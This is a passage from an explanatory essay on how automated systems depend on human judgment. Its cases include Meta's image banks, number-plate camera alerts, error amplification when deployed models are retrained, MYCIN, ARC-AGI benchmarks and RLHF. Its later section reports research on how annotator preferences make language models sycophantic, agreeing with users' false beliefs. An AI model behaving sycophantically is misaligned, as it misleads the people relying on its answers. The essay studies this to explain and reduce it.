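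The averages are equal only under simple assumptions. Separate judgments also produce clusters of errors when reviewers share a mistake, as they did with the abortion posts. Judging an image once leaves time to judge it carefully. If two reviewers have to agree and their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong verdict falls to 0.04% and the average number of wrong removals to 0.4, with two reviews instead of 1,000. But people may post the same picture to praise something or to condemn it, and a single verdict can't suit both uses.

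### The police cartoon in Meta's matching bank

Meta calls its reference lists Media Matching Service banks. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains how they work. When reviewers add an image to a bank, software converts it into a string of data called a hash. The software compares this hash with those of images that users post. If it finds a match, it takes the action that staff have chosen for that bank, which may be to delete the post, add a warning screen or, if the bank holds acceptable images, leave the post alone. Some banks check only new uploads, and others also scan what is already on the platform. The software relies entirely on the judgement of the people who filled the bank and does not assess whether an image breaks a rule.

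In September 2020, during widespread protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest, with three officers beating a person on the ground and a motto that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the comment because the cartoon matched one in a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. By then, the comment had received three views and no complaints.

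The cartoon broke none of Meta's rules, and Meta told the Board that a reviewer had put it in the bank by mistake. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before anything was added to this kind of bank, so either two people misjudged the cartoon or the safeguard failed. The Board did not settle which in its decision.

Meta also removed identical posts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won, but each successful appeal restored only one post and left the cartoon in the bank. Meta rejected the Colombian user's appeal and kept the comment down under a different policy, on violence and incitement. It later admitted that this second decision was also wrong.

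Meta's software for detecting entries with many successful appeals alerted the engineering team around the time of the removal, but nobody had reviewed the entry when the Oversight Board raised the case a month later. Meta then restored the comment and reversed all the other removals, along with the penalties on users' accounts. Meta told the Board how many posts were involved but barred it from disclosing the number, so the 215 appeals are only a lower bound.

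A few successful appeals should have been enough to raise suspicion. Suppose that 2% of the entries in a bank are wrong and that reviewers decide appeals correctly 98% of the time, independently of one another. After one successful appeal against an entry, the probability that it is wrong is 50%, and after two it is 98%. In practice, somewhat more evidence would be necessary, because reviewers make some of the same mistakes and a user can win an appeal on the context of one post even when the entry is right, but 210 successful appeals were more than enough.

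The Board recommended that Meta reassess entries with high rates of appeal and successful appeal, limit how long a wrong entry can stay in a bank after someone identifies it for review, and publish the rate of wrong entries for each policy. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta accepted the first recommendation in part. It expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals if they make up a reasonable share of the total. For some established banks, staff identify entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours, but Meta set no common time limit for fixing the problems they find.

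Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that such figures would mislead without context because a later step in the process may correct an earlier error. That may often be true, but in the cartoon case the later steps were the appeals and the alert, and neither corrected the entry.

### A missing pair of digits

In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, stopped the car journalist Joel Feder because of an incomplete entry in a national police database. He was testing a Range Rover that its manufacturer had lent him. The car had a New Jersey manufacturer's plate, 34 10 DTM, a type on which the last two digits are printed much smaller than the other characters.

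Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the stop to a photo shoot in Los Angeles, where someone misplaced another of the manufacturer's plates, 34 03 DTM. The company reported it lost. The resulting entry in the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI database that police share nationwide, read 34 DTM, without the small digits.

A police statement in FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* dates the entry to 24 June. Cameras run by Flock Safety, which supplies number-plate readers to police departments, produced alerts for Feder's car on 26 and 28 June. Feder (2026) writes in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates* that officers had been trying to find the car for days but kept losing it because he parked it in his garage. On 28 June, four police cars boxed him and his wife in outside a shop.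 The officers kept their hands on their holsters but did not draw their guns. One of them told Feder that four other cars with similar plates were triggering alerts around Minnesota that week.

The first mistake was the data entry, which omitted the small digits. A hundred plates could fit the pattern of 34, two more digits and DTM, so the entry no longer identified a single plate.

The matching design determined what happened to that entry. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Flock's spokesman, Joshua Thomas, defended the software by saying it had been asked to find 34 DTM and had found it. Thomas added that the car would have triggered an alert even if the 10 had been full size. He said police want alerts for partial matches because they sometimes have only part of a plate at first.

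Accounts differ on whether the camera missed the small digits. FOX 9 describes a misreading, but Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, denies that there was one. According to Thomas, it made no difference whether the camera missed them. If the camera had read every character and the software had required an exact match, the software would have flagged neither Feder's car nor the lost plate, because neither reads 34 DTM. Partial matching allowed an entry that exactly matched no real plate to match as many as a hundred.

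Partial matching is useful when a witness remembers only half a plate. Here, though, whoever made the entry presumably meant it to be complete. Software could treat the two situations differently if police marked which entries were partial, or it could warn officers whenever a plate has characters that the entry lacks.

The officers' check was the last chance to catch the mistake before the stop. One officer looked up 34 DTM in NCIC, which returned the same faulty entry that had caused the alert. The department later said that an officer checking the plate by hand would have received the same information. That shows only that the check was not independent, unlike the check against tax records in the British benefit cases.

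The alert also came with a photograph in which, according to Feder, the 10 was clearly visible. The record would still have seemed to the officers to fit the car, because NCIC listed a lost manufacturer's plate and the car had a manufacturer's plate. The officers surrounded the car before they checked its vehicle identification number. That check did not depend on the faulty entry, and it came back clean.

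Flock told FOX 9 that police should treat an alert as a lead and verify it independently before they stop anyone. This is sound advice, and Flock did not make the original error. But the company had chosen to send partial matches without a warning about the extra characters, so officers had to notice a difference that the software could have flagged.

Langley accepts that training won't prevent every human mistake. In Feder's interview *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, he explains that Flock therefore withholds an alert when the software is unsure of even one character. That safeguard covers errors in reading a plate but not errors in the list, because the software can read 34 DTM with high confidence and still match it with a bad entry.

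### Counting wrong alerts

Published error rates for number-plate cameras mostly measure misread plates rather than wrongful stops. Flock's cameras read about 20 billion plates a month. FOX 9 reports that they capture 93% correctly, which would leave 1.4 billion errors a month. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras*, uses the company's figure of 99% and arrives at 200 million. Most misread plates trigger no alert because they match nothing on a police list. Feder's stop might not be in either total, since Flock counts his plate as correctly read.

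Flock Safety prefers another figure, fewer than nine human-reported errors per million alerts. This figure is more relevant, but it depends on whether officers report mistaken alerts and whether they count an alert as mistaken when the software matched the list as designed.

404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes an audit by the Los Angeles police department's inspector general of what happened after the alerts in August and September 2025. Officers accepted 161 alerts as accurate plate matches, then found that the cars were not stolen. The department recovered 337 stolen cars in the same two months, about two for every such false alarm. The audit covered cameras from three companies, including Flock, and does not establish that all 161 alerts led to a stop.

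Many of these entries were correct when police made them, but nobody removed the plate from the list after the owner recovered the car or reported that it had not been stolen. The department blamed delays by other police forces and by owners. Its own policy required officers to try to verify an alert before a stop, but they often failed to do so. A manual from the county sheriff's department (LASD), *09-004 Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) System*, also warns that alerts may be based on outdated information.

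### When a model's errors become its training labels

A trained model's errors can grow if people act on its predictions and then retrain it on the results, whereas a wrong entry in a list stays the same until someone changes it. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts that a patient is dying, doctors may stop trying to cure the patient and provide only comfort. The patient may then die because of that decision, and the hospital will record a death that seems to confirm the prediction.

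Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die even with full treatment. The model identifies 60 of them, but it also predicts death for 90 patients who would have survived. In the worst case, doctors follow every prediction and all 150 die.

| | If all patients had full treatment | According to the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 190 |
| Share of predicted deaths that were correct | 40% | 100% |
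| Share of deaths that the model predicted | 60% | 79% |

Anyone who checks the model against the records will conclude that it never raises a false alarm. A new model trained on those records will learn that patients like the 90 usually die. These label errors are systematic, and each round of retraining can add more.

Adam and colleagues simulated this process with about 31,000 hospital records. They trained models on patients from 1996 to 1998 to predict death within 48 hours, then updated them year by year up to 2019. Before each update, they changed the label from survival to death for every patient whose death the model had wrongly predicted. They tested each updated model on the following year's patients.

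The threshold that gave the best initial F1 score, which combines precision and recall, produced false alarms for 19% of the patients who survived. A stricter threshold with a 9% false alarm rate started with a slightly lower F1 score, but from about 2002 the models that used it performed better on average. A hospital that chooses the threshold with the best results at launch may therefore have a worse model a few years later.

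Larger neural networks also deteriorated faster when the false alarm rate was 20%, because they could fit the corrupted labels more closely. At 10%, size made no clear difference. Without the feedback loop, the largest network eventually outperformed the simplest model, so a comparison that ignored the loop would have led to the wrong choice. Standard techniques that limit how closely a network fits its training data reduced the deterioration considerably.

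In another test, the researchers started with a false alarm rate of 20% but let only half of the false alarms, chosen at random, change a label. These models deteriorated less than models whose stricter threshold produced half as many false alarms. A stricter threshold prevents only borderline errors, while random correction also catches some errors that the model makes with great confidence. This suggests that when doctors sometimes overrule a model, they protect both their patients and the model's future training data.

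The corrupted labels were hard to find afterwards. The researchers tried three detection methods on separate data about income and credit risk. On the income data, all three found random label errors better than chance, but errors from the feedback loop were harder to detect. On the credit data, none beat chance at finding the loop's errors. On the hospital data, the most effective remedy was to leave out of each update every patient the model had predicted would die, which also discarded many correct labels.

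These results come from a simulation, and the main experiments assumed that every false alarm changed the outcome. The process would be slower if doctors questioned predictions or if treatment didn't always determine whether a patient lived. However, Adam and colleagues cite an analysis of a deployed system, which found that the property website Zillow's price estimates amplified errors in house prices.

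The same could happen on a platform that trained a classifier on its own automatic removals. Every copy of the Colombian cartoon would enter the training data as a violation, and the classifier might learn to remove other drawings of police violence that no reviewer had put in a bank.

### One correction for everyone

A mistake in a stored judgment can be corrected once for everyone, which is the best reply to these worries. Suppose 10% of the people who wrongly lose a post appeal, and every appeal succeeds. With a separate judgment for each copy, 20 wrong removals lead to two appeals, and 18 posts stay down. With a stored judgment, an average of 18 posts also stay down if each appeal restores only the appealed post. But if staff delete the entry and restore every copy after the first successful appeal, no posts stay down. Storing judgments can therefore do less lasting harm than judging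 each case separately, but only if staff correct the list after successful appeals.

Defenders of automation can also argue that a consistent bias is easier to measure than the scattered biases of many people. The Los Angeles inspector general could count 161 false alarms because the cameras had logged the alerts. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the bias in the health-care product because its scores were on record. To study the bias of thousands of officers who stop cars on their own suspicion, researchers would need reliable records of the stops and of the cars the officers let pass.

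This argument is plausible, but the Los Angeles audit can't show which method wrongs more drivers because it did not compare alerts with stops that officers made without them. Measuring an error helps the public only if someone outside the organisation can see the result, and Meta withheld the number of cartoon removals and the error rates of its banks.

A correction can reach everyone only if staff can trace a decision to the entry or label behind it. Police in Minnesota did this during the stop by making a few calls to the people who ran the manufacturer's fleet. Tracing is much harder for a retrained model, whose mistakes may come from thousands of labels. Adam and colleagues suggest asking doctors for their opinion just before and just after they see a prediction, for a random sample of patients. The answers would show how much the model influences the doctors, and engineers could leave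 cases with unreliable predictions out of the next update.

An appeal also has to be able to correct the original record. Plymouth's police could suppress further alerts in their own Flock system, but that would not stop alerts in the next town, and only the agency that had made the NCIC entry could edit it. The incident report names that agency as the Los Angeles police, while Feder's later interview with Langley names it as the county sheriff's department. An officer advised the manufacturer to contact Los Angeles and have the mistake corrected.

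Before that happened, police in Nebraska stopped another journalist in another of the manufacturer's cars over the same entry (Esterdahl, 2026, *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop*, published on 15 July). This time the identification number didn't help, because the car had never been sold or registered in the usual way and the officer couldn't find it in the database. A replacement plate had reached the regional fleet office the day before, but nobody had fitted it yet.

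Both this entry and the cartoon remained in use after people had recognised the mistake, so correction needs a deadline. Langley proposes that any police force should be able to challenge an NCIC entry, which would disappear unless the force that made it defended it within perhaps a day or a week. He also suggests that all entries expire after 7 or 30 days unless police renew them. Expiry after 7 days would not have prevented police from stopping Feder four days after the entry was made, but it would have prevented the stop in Nebraska. Expiry after 30 days would have prevented neither stop.

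Deadlines have a drawback, since a busy police force will sometimes forget to renew the entry for a car that is still missing. Someone also has to decide what happens when a deadline passes without an answer. Deleting the entry is reasonable for a lost number plate, but for a bank of child abuse images it would be safer to keep blocking the image and pass the overdue case to a more senior reviewer.

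## How dependence on human input compares with general intelligence

A thoughtful person could have seen that the Colombian cartoon did not belong among images of criminal organisations, or that Feder's number plate had two digits too many. The software did not, and it is tempting to blame its narrowness. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A narrow system's skill comes largely from knowledge that its builders put in.
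2. That knowledge runs out in situations the builders did not foresee.
3. General intelligence is the ability to cope with such situations without further human help.
4. So narrow systems need people where general ones would not.

The argument fits early rule-based programs well, and one from the 1970s still provides its clearest illustration.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge of one field, often as rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called such programs "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually didn't recognise their own limits.

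His main example was MYCIN, which asked doctors about patients with meningitis or bacterial infections of the blood and recommended antibiotics. Used as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. But its rules covered only things like bacteria, symptoms, tests and treatments, and contained nothing about doctors, hospitals, illness or death.

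If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were up. *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, attributes the likely death to the fluid the damaged intestines keep losing while the antibiotic works. MYCIN's rules matched facts about the patient to a treatment without predicting what would happen next. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered the effects of each treatment, but the program contained only their conclusions.

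McCarthy expected the physician to notice that the diarrhoea also needed treatment. He wrote that MYCIN did reasonably well "provided the user has common sense". In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the lecture's final part, he said that programs can do many useful things without common sense of their own, and gave MYCIN and chess programs as examples. A member of the audience suggested that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense.

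### Skill that the builders supply

When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, since their builders may have done the learning for them. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations, each with the right action, and handles a new situation by copying the action from the most similar one. With enough examples it could master any video game, but it would still fail in a situation unlike any it had stored.

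Chollet separates a system's own contribution from its builders' by distinguishing two meanings of generalization, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. System-centric generalization requires only that a situation is new to the system, while developer-aware generalization requires that it is also new to the developers. Suppose engineers look at some photographs of horses and write a rule for recognising them, and the software then correctly labels the first horse it receives. The software has generalized in the system-centric sense but not in the developer-aware sense, because the engineers had prepared it for horses.

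Chollet also describes four degrees of generalization.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local | New examples of a known task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | A wide range of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee | Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
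| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | Human beings |

In 2019 François Chollet placed the neural networks of the time at the level of local generalization. One of them, OpenAI Five, had beaten top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

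The people who build an AI system do not always need the skill they want it to have. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, were not world champions themselves. If they had entered the move they thought best for every position, the program could not have played better than they did. Instead they gave it the rules, the aim of winning and a way to search for moves, and it found moves they could not have predicted. AlphaZero needed even less human input. People defined the task and what counted as success for both programs, but the programs worked out much of how to play well.

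It is also hard to calculate how much a system depends on its builders. Chollet proposes a formal measure of how far a task goes beyond a system's training. Roughly, it divides the length of the shortest program that solves the task, given the best solution found in training, by the length of the shortest program that solves it from scratch. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) objects that these lengths depend on the programming language. If they are 1 and 100, the ratio is 0.01 and the task counts as almost familiar. In a language that makes both programs a million units longer, the ratio is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or nearly 1, and the same task counts as almost entirely new. Even if researchers agreed on one language, no procedure could compute these lengths in general. Chollet's informal distinction is still useful, since it is often clear whether the developers had seen a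 task before.

### Situations nobody foresaw

Unlike a chessboard, a road can contain things that no one anticipated. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* lists tornadoes, blizzards, tumbleweed and sheets of styrofoam among the things a driver may meet. People handle these with knowledge that has nothing to do with driving. A system without that knowledge needs training for each rare event, and Brooks, a roboticist, expects such cases to take decades to find and fix. He therefore recommends putting "boxes around our AI systems" and controlling where people apply them, as Uber did when it kept its test cars to mapped routes.

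Brooks also observes that most successful AI systems have a person who makes up for their weaknesses. A search engine's user picks out the useful results, and a robot vacuum cleaner's owner frees it when it gets stuck. Sometimes the company hides this person. Brooks describes shops without checkouts where remote workers spent an hour or more per customer watching videos to see what the customer had taken. Brooks also claims that language models cannot reason at all, which newer models have disproved, but his advice about limiting systems doesn't depend on that claim.

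Narrow systems can handle some situations that nobody foresaw. A car that stops for any large object in its path doesn't need to recognise a sofa to stop for one. Many failures also happen in situations that people did foresee, such as a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in the Uber case, or the gaps in HMRC's travel data. In these cases people had the relevant knowledge but failed to build it into the system or act on it, so the software's lack of general intelligence is at most part of the explanation.

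### What general intelligence can do without

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine accounts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and proposes a scheme that rates performance separately from generality. Under this scheme, a system can outperform every human and still be narrow, and the paper puts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in this group. It rates software that detects toxic comments as narrow but "competent", which means at least as good as the median skilled adult. It rates the chatbots of 2023 as general but only "emerging", the lowest level of AI performance in the scheme.

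In their view, a general system must be able to learn new skills, because nobody can prepare it for every possible use. It must also recognise when to ask a person for help. This second requirement is sensible, although it conflicts with the idea that general intelligence copes without further human help. A good doctor who suspects a rare disease calls a specialist, whereas MYCIN recommended tetracycline for cholera without indicating that the case was outside its competence.

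People also depend heavily on one another for what they know. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) includes learning from instruction among the abilities a general system should have. It proposes comparing AI systems with adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, so even the human standard includes years of teaching. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to build what the other builds. A person can learn to build both by watching, but still needs an example to watch.

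General intelligence depends on the kind of help a system can use. McCarthy said that the methods then available for changing programs amounted to "education by brain surgery", because someone had to alter the program itself, whereas a colleague who forgets that cholera patients need fluids only has to be told. General intelligence would be more accurately defined as the ability to learn from experience and from the explanations, examples and advice that people give one another, without the builders having to alter the system for each new task. A language model that applies a new moderation policy as soon as it receives the text has a limited form of this ability.

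On this definition, generality is a matter of degree, as Chollet says explicitly. He points out that human intelligence is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme of Morris and colleagues for having only two settings, narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels instead, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered.

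Self-driving cars show why two categories, narrow and general, are too few. Chollet uses a car that can drive itself anywhere as an example of broad generalization, while Morris and colleagues would class the same car as narrow. Both descriptions are reasonable, but calling the car narrow groups it with a spam filter, which needs far more help from its builders when circumstances change.

### What the models of 2026 can do

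Results on the tests Chollet helped to create show how his 2019 verdict on existing systems became outdated. In the original test, ARC-AGI-1, a system must work out the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares from only a few examples. Language models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had been trained on the test's public examples, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing power. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

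*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a harder test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. To score each level, the number of actions a typical successful human needed is divided by the number the model needed, and the result is squared. The score is capped for very efficient play. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

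In March 2026, the highest score among the leading models was 0.5%. People could raise the results on particular games by writing strategies into the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With one such harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. This is what Chollet means by "buying" skill, since the harness contained what its makers had learned about some games, and that knowledge didn't help the model with a different one.

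Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well without such strategies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In the second setup, at the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

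These models can work out the rules and goals of new games from their own experience, without labelled examples of those games. This is strong evidence against the view that AI systems can only do what their builders have prepared them for. It is weaker evidence about how they would handle situations like the one in Austin, where a Waymo car blocked an ambulance. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it does not call Astra an AGI.

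Some of the skill may also come from practice on similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that developers' training data already covered the two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numerical colour code although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The foundation deliberately made its private games unlike the public ones, which limits this advantage but may not remove it.

A high score on one test of generality does not guarantee a high score on another. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. Even general-purpose models differ greatly in how well they cope with new situations.

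General models also still depend heavily on people. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing before anyone gives them a task. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argued in April that reasoning models could automate a field only if they had absorbed enough knowledge of it and had an exact way to check their answers during training, and that supplying both was expensive. Astra's results cast doubt on how strict that limit is. Much of the human contribution has moved to an earlier stage, where it serves many tasks at once.

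### Why a list of behaviours is not enough

Greater generality makes it harder to specify good behaviour in advance. Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin with the example of a toaster, whose designer makes sure that bread and the heating element are safe together. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind, so if someone puts cloth in the toaster, the cloth may catch fire.

Deep Blue's programmers could not check its behaviour in every position, because there are far too many chess positions to list. They could be confident only that its moves would tend to lead to a win. A general system would act in thousands of settings, including some that no human had ever encountered. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that its builders would have to specify good behaviour in terms of consequences, for example by requiring that its actions not harm people. This works only if the system can predict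 the consequences of its actions.

"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, compares the builders of a general AI to an engineer who promises that an aeroplane is very safe but has no idea how it will fly, or whether it will flap its wings. To justify such a promise, the builders would have to verify what the system is trying to do, because they couldn't test what it does in every setting.

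Specifying consequences does not settle every difficult case, because "harm" can be as hard to apply as "vehicle". For example, a surgeon cuts a patient open, and an honest diagnosis can cause great distress. The builders would no longer need to list every permitted action, but someone would still have to decide which outcomes count as harmful and how to weigh them against benefits.

People can also limit what a general system may do. Morris and colleagues treat capability and autonomy as separate, and say people might build an AGI but choose not to let it act on its own. This applies Brooks's advice to a much more capable system, and gives people time to check proposed actions they could not have listed beforehand.

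### How annotators' tastes enter a general model

Some developers of general models publish policies, called specifications, that describe how the models should behave in a very wide range of situations. Developers also write grading rubrics, which list the criteria for scoring an answer. A rubric for medical advice might give three points for the correct dose and two for saying when to see a doctor. A model may already be able to give both facts, but the rubric determines how much each one counts towards the score.

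Another common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers use these preference labels to train a reward model that predicts annotators' choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Annotators' choices depend on more than the quality of the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that longer answers can look more helpful than they are, that annotators' standards drift over time, and that people may welcome caution in a safety-critical setting but dislike it in casual conversation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict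 on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The result therefore depends heavily on whose labels the developers keep, though the new verdicts weren't necessarily better, since consistent annotators can be consistently wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a shared taste can pass from annotators into a model and grow stronger on the way. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The reward model commonly assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is

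P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Suppose a user says something false, and annotators prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the mistake in 60% of comparisons. The agreeing answer then earns a reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

An idealised version of the next training step multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With a reward gap of 0.41, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. The results below assume that the model agreed with the user 30% of the time before this training.

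| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

Annotators who slightly prefer agreement can therefore produce a model that agrees almost every time. The same process is useful when annotators have good judgment. If they preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, a β of 5 would reduce agreement from 30% to about 5%. As with other labels, the harm comes from biases that annotators share, since random misclicks would only weaken the effect.

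A model that is already confident of the truth is much less affected. If it agreed with the false belief only once in 1,000 answers, a β of 5 would increase this rate but keep it below one in 100, even if annotators preferred agreement. Real training only approximates the formula, but in the researchers' experiments reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration tested.

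Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. The penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy the model already had. Someone must also decide that agreeing with a false belief is a fault, even though the annotators preferred it.

### Competence and purpose

People help an AI system do a task well, and they also determine what the task is and what counts as doing it well. The argument from unforeseen situations is mainly about the first of these, competence. Burnell and colleagues make a related distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do, and say that developers need to evaluate both.

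MYCIN lacked competence when it overlooked the cholera patient's loss of fluid. Waymo's question about the school bus also concerned competence, since the bus's signals were either active or not, and a better system might not have needed to ask. Other questions concern purpose, and more knowledge of the world cannot by itself settle them. Examples include whether a platform should show graphic war footage to raise awareness, and how long an advertiser should wait before using a dead celebrity's picture.

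Some cases involve both a choice of purpose and a question of fact. In the American health-care programmes, people had to choose whether to help the sickest patients or those likely to cost the most. The factual question was whether cost was a good measure of sickness. A more capable system might have warned the hospital that it was not, but someone would still have had to act on the warning.

A more competent system may need to be told less about what people want. In McCarthy's example, a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top. A judge will side with the customer, because anyone should know that birds fly. If the bird is a penguin and the customer refuses to pay full price because the top is a waste, the judge will side with the builder, unless the customer had said that the bird couldn't fly. A capable builder can infer what customers ordinarily want, but needs to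 be told when a customer wants something unusual.

A very capable system might work out what a customer wants without being told, perhaps from their photographs or shopping. It might predict many people's wishes better than they could express them. This is a serious objection to the idea that people will always have to spell out what they want. But the system would still need evidence about those people, and its predictions could be wrong.

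Sometimes people have not decided what they want, so there is no settled wish to predict. In H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, the rule-makers had not decided how much quiet to give up for a child's toy car. A system could forecast what they would say if asked, or they could let it choose, but by letting it choose they would be deciding who has authority over the park. GPT-6 Astra didn't face this problem in the ARC games. Nobody told it the goals, but the designers had written a winning condition into each game, so there was a correct answer to find.

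Narrow systems often need their builders' help in unfamiliar situations that a more general system could handle alone. But the general system may still need people to decide what it is for, and greater ability does not necessarily correct a mistake in those decisions. Shapira and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which sycophancy tended to increase with model size. The larger models were generally more capable, but they tended to agree with more of what users got wrong. Those studies covered older models, and the trend may not hold for current ones.
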